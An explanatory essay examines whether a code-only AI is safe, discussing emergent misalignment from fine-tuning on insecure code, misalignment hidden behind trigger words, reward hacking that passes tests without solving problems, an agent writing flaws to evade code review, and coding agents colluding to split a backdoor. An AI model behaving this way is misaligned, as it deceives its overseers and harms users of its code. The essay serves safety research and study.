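A general code writer is narrow only in its output format, which places few limits on what it can do. A general-purpose language such as Python can express any computation that a computer can carry out, given enough time and memory. Unlike a chess engine, which can't write programs, a code writer can output programs that play chess, forecast sales, move a robot arm or train another AI model.

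Any text can be put inside a program. Putting a persuasive letter in quotation marks and adding an instruction to print it makes a valid Python program about a dozen characters longer than the letter. A filter that passes only valid Python would let the letter through.

Writing a useful program also requires knowledge of its subject. Suppose a bank wants a program to calculate January's interest on a loan of $100,000 at 6% a year. If the program counts the actual days, the interest is 100,000 × 0.06 × 31/365, or $509.59. Under another common convention, every month has 30 days and every year 360, which gives $500. A program using either convention runs without an error, and only someone who knows about loans would think to ask which one the contract uses. A program for a laboratory machine that copies DNA has to heat the sample to about 95 °C, because the two strands separate at roughly that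 temperature.

The bank could put the convention in its request. Given a complete specification, a code-writing system needs little knowledge of banking, just as AlphaDev needed no knowledge of the lists that people would sort with its routines. But people rarely write complete specifications, and a system that understands ordinary requests about loans and customers already knows a good deal about the world. Companies also sell this ability to people who don't want software, as Anthropic does with Claude Cowork, its product for office work.

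### The four premises applied to code

A system that writes only code satisfies premise 1, that the system emits only one kind of output, if "kind" refers to the format. But in a general-purpose language, the premise doesn't limit the content, because a program can contain or produce every other kind of output. Even if nobody runs the program, a reviewer can read a letter written inside it. A restricted language can restore the limit. For example, a language that has only instructions for comparing and moving numbers has no place for a letter.

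Premise 2, the power to refuse, depends on how the program starts. It holds if a person has to start each program, although that person may approve nearly everything. It fails if an agent runs its own commands or merged code is deployed automatically, unless an automatic check can still refuse the program. The eBPF verifier and a proof checker can do this, so premise 2 still holds for the rules they check.

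General-purpose code never satisfies premise 3, that harmful outputs are few or recognisable. No method recognises every harmful program, and vulnerabilities are common in generated code. A restricted language, or a proof that the code meets a specification, makes the premise hold for the harms that the language or specification covers. For the online shop, those harms might include deleting an active customer's account but not erasing a gift card's balance.

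Premise 4 is about the system that writes the code, so checking the programs can't make it true. AlphaDev satisfies it, which shows that writing code doesn't by itself require broad abilities. A proof about a program can make premise 4 matter less, but only on the points that the proof covers.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

An experiment with insecure code gives some of the most direct evidence on premise 4. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the results of fine-tuning OpenAI's general model GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further on new examples. They first released the finding in February 2025.

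The dataset had 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with code without mentioning security, and the answer was code with a vulnerability and no explanation. In one example, the user asked for a function that copies a file, and the function in the answer also let everyone on the computer change the copy.

After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks, as the researchers expected. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it answered that AI should enslave humans. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. Across eight such questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

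They compared the model with three others:

- They trained one on secure answers to the same 6,000 requests.
- They trained another on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for example for teaching.
- They trained a third to comply with harmful requests.

None of the three showed similar misalignment. The teaching version is the most informative because the model learned from the same code, and only the reason for writing it differed. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples causes the misalignment. An assistant that gives a user vulnerable code without a warning is either careless or hostile, and the model may have learned to behave that way in general.

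The third comparison shows that the effect differs from an ordinary loss of safeguards. The model trained to comply went along with harmful requests. The insecure-code model usually still refused them, but it gave harmful advice when people asked it harmless questions.

### Misaligned answers in the form of code

Two of the later experiments are directly relevant to a system that can only write code. In one, the researchers asked the eight questions again but required answers as Python text. Every model they had trained on insecure code gave a larger share of misaligned answers, including some that had shown no misalignment when they could answer normally. Restricting such a model to code could therefore make its answers misaligned more often, at least when the format resembles the training examples.

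The other experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a coding model that its maker, Alibaba Cloud, hadn't yet trained to chat. After fine-tuning, it answered every question with code. Betley and colleagues placed each question inside the code of a small website and let the model continue the code. The version trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, unlike the version trained on secure code. One answer was a line of script that would display "join my cult" in a visitor's browser.

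That script is also typical insecure code, so it's hard to tell whether the model had generalised or only repeated what it had learned. The researchers filtered out answers that contained only insecure code and checked by hand that most of the rest contained something more, but they advise caution about the exact rates. The experiment does show that code-only output can carry opinions and messages to people.

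### How far the result extends

The training examples were extreme, since every one contained a vulnerability. Betley and colleagues cite later work in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and a little further training on good examples greatly reduced it. Ordinary code also has flaws, but probably in a much smaller share of examples. The researchers also acknowledge that a model's answers to their questions may not predict how much harm it would do in practice.

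GPT-4o was already a general model, so it could still talk about marriage after training on 6,000 coding tasks. The experiment showed that its behavior in different fields was connected. A company that fine-tunes a general model for one coding task may change how the model behaves everywhere else, and testing only its code wouldn't reveal this.

The effect was also stronger in more capable models. It was nearly absent in the weaker ones, while GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers about half the time.

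Insecure code is one of several kinds of training data that can produce this effect. Betley and colleagues also produced it with number sequences that often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. They describe how other researchers soon produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports. Up to 40% of those models' answers were misaligned.

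Part of the explanation seems to be that models already contain something like a villainous persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of harmful training all use. When the researchers removed this pattern throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model with no harmful training, misalignment rose to as much as 45.4%.

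Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. A model trained only on code might never have learned a villain persona, but it would also struggle to understand customers' requests.

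Emergent misalignment can also be hard to notice. Betley and colleagues trained models that gave misaligned answers only when a certain word appeared in the request. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can similarly hide the misalignment until a particular context brings it out. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is uneven even without a trigger. A short list of test questions may therefore miss it.

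An even narrower output than code does not prevent broad misalignment either. A reward model outputs only a score for another AI model's answer, and developers use these scores to train that model. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found that reward models also become broadly misaligned after narrow harmful training, without losing much of their general ability. The misalignment can then spread to the models trained on their scores.

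For companies that build code-writing systems, reward hacking is probably a more realistic source of trouble than deliberately insecure training examples. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Developers often train these systems on whether their programs pass tests, which rewards cheating whenever the tests miss it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes a system that wrote "let's hack" and then did so. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which learning to cheat like this also led to broad misalignment. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), further training on artificial documents, a proposed remedy, doesn't prevent it.

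### Putting an oracle's code into a robot

Some defenders of oracles accept that a useful system will have broad knowledge, and try to make it safe through how it selects its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would take in a question and a possible answer and return the probability that the answer is correct. Each pair would have one correct probability, so the system could not select an answer for its effect on people.

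In the comments on the LessWrong post announcing the paper, also titled *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one reader argued that such a system becomes an agent as soon as anyone acts on its advice. The user mattmacdermott, apparently the paper's co-author Matt MacDermott, disagreed. He wrote that powerful agents are worrying because they select their outputs to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes, so their outputs have to vary with what people are going to do. An oracle selects its answer by a criterion such as truth, which stays the same whatever people do with the answer. He set aside self-fulfilling predictions.

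This is a good argument, and it affects how well code review works. Suppose an AI agent has the goal of destroying the online shop's customer records. If the shop reviews every program, the agent will write one with a flaw that the reviewer is likely to miss. If the shop runs programs unread, the agent has no need to hide the flaw. An oracle of the kind mattmacdermott describes would write the same program in both cases. The program might contain mistakes, but the oracle wouldn't have selected them to get past the reviewer, so review and testing would remain about as effective as they are against honest mistakes.

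Another commenter accepted that acting on an oracle's answers is probably safe if some random process connects the answers to the world, but added that many people want to use the answers very directly. They might ask the oracle what code to put into a robot and then, in the commenter's words, "just put the code into the robot". The commenter asked whether an oracle trained only on truth could end up pushing the world in some direction when people use it this way. No one in the thread replied.

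An oracle that chooses a robot's program could probably cause harm even without a goal of its own, because the robot would act on the goal in the user's question. "Which program should I put into my robot?" makes sense only if the robot is for something. Suppose a warehouse owner asks for the program that moves the most boxes per hour. A truthful oracle names the best program by that measure. If the quickest route crosses a walkway, the robot will take that route all day, even when people are in the way.

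So even if mattmacdermott's argument is right about the oracle, the robot may still be unsafe. The argument rules out a program that the oracle selected to deceive its reader, but not one that efficiently pursues a badly stated aim. He also agreed that people could build a dangerous agent by connecting an oracle to the world in a feedback loop. If the system writes code, they could ask it to write the connecting program, which was trivial in Tallinn's example.

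Another critic in the thread doubted that people could easily avoid building an agent by accident, because any consistent path from an oracle's outputs to the world may be enough to make it an agent, even without a feedback loop. The critic's example was an AI that only classifies chess moves by quality, which becomes a chess player as soon as somebody labels its outputs "moves". Similarly, a system that ranks programs by how well they fit a request becomes an agent once a computer automatically runs the top-ranked program.

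### Whether a code writer can be an oracle

The truth criterion fits a probability better than a program. Given what the system knows, the question "How likely is it that this program will delete an active customer's account?" has one correct answer. But many programs would correctly fulfill the request "Write a program that deletes old accounts", and they vary in speed, readability and how they handle unusual cases. The truth criterion doesn't determine which one the system writes, so the choice depends on whatever else the system learned in training.

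In the thread, mattmacdermott gave a rough guide to when training produces dangerous agents. He thought the risk was higher if training rewards outcomes in the world, if those outcomes take a long time to appear, and if more of the world lies between the model and the outcome. A system trained on a company's share price over several years would be at the dangerous end, and one trained only on scores for its outputs would be at the safe end.

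A model that learns to imitate programs written by people is near the safe end. If its developer also rewards programs that pass tests, the reward depends on what happens when the program runs, but only for a few seconds in a sandbox. A model rewarded for a shop's sales in the year after the shop installed its program would be close to the dangerous end. Training on tests already moves a code-writing model some way from a pure oracle, and demand for useful software is likely to move it further, because customers care about what a program achieves.

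*Underspecification of Oracle AI* examines oracles, systems that only make predictions. It argues that an oracle blind to the effects of its own predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody yet knows how to design the training to make it more likely. If so, developers can't assume that a code writer selects programs without regard to their effects just because they intended it to.

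Scientist AI could still be useful for judging programs that another system wrote. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail, which estimates the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The shop could submit each generated program and refuse any with an estimated risk above, say, one in 1,000. They add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards. A guardrail for a general code writer would therefore need broad abilities too, and its safety would depend on its lack of goals.

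### Limiting one property at a time

Bengio and colleagues describe agency as a combination of affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (its tendency to prefer some outcomes to others), and intelligence (its ability to acquire and use knowledge). They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would avoid most risks of losing control.

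Developers can make an agent narrow by training it on limited data for a single task, such as driving, and restricting its actions to that task. Bengio and colleagues think such agents might be safe to operate if their limited capabilities make the risk of losing control small enough, but warn that narrow systems could still collude. Two coding agents, for instance, might each write half of a backdoor, one in a library and the other in a program that uses it, with each half looking harmless by itself.

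A self-driving car can steer, accelerate and brake, and its designers know every action it can take. A code writer can only emit text, but if its programs run automatically, it can indirectly do anything the computer's permissions allow. Its affordances therefore depend mostly on how people set up that computer, and they can range from those of the order script's sandbox to those of an administrator's account with access to every record the shop has.

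The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes ways to limit autonomy, generality and intelligence separately.

It recommends sandboxes for limiting autonomy. If an AI system writes code, the limit has to cover the programs it writes as well as the system itself. Even if the shop shut down its agent every evening, the nightly deletion program would still run.

To limit generality, developers can use machine unlearning, which suppresses a model's abilities in a chosen field. The shop doesn't need a code writer that knows how to make a biological virus more dangerous, so it would lose nothing if that knowledge were removed. But a code writer needs to know much about how attackers exploit software in order to avoid and repair vulnerabilities. The Consensus acknowledges that unlearning also removes some good uses and that making it last has been a persistent problem. Leaving material out of the training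 data seems to last better. In one study it cites, a model whose developers had filtered out text about biological hazards was over ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as models treated after training.

Many tasks don't need the best model, so a company can limit the intelligence of the one it uses. A weaker model can write a script that averages order values, and it may be less able to hide a flaw from a reviewer. But tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest that weaker models also tend to make more unintentional mistakes. A company that chose a weaker model to guard against deliberate sabotage would probably have more accidental vulnerabilities to find.
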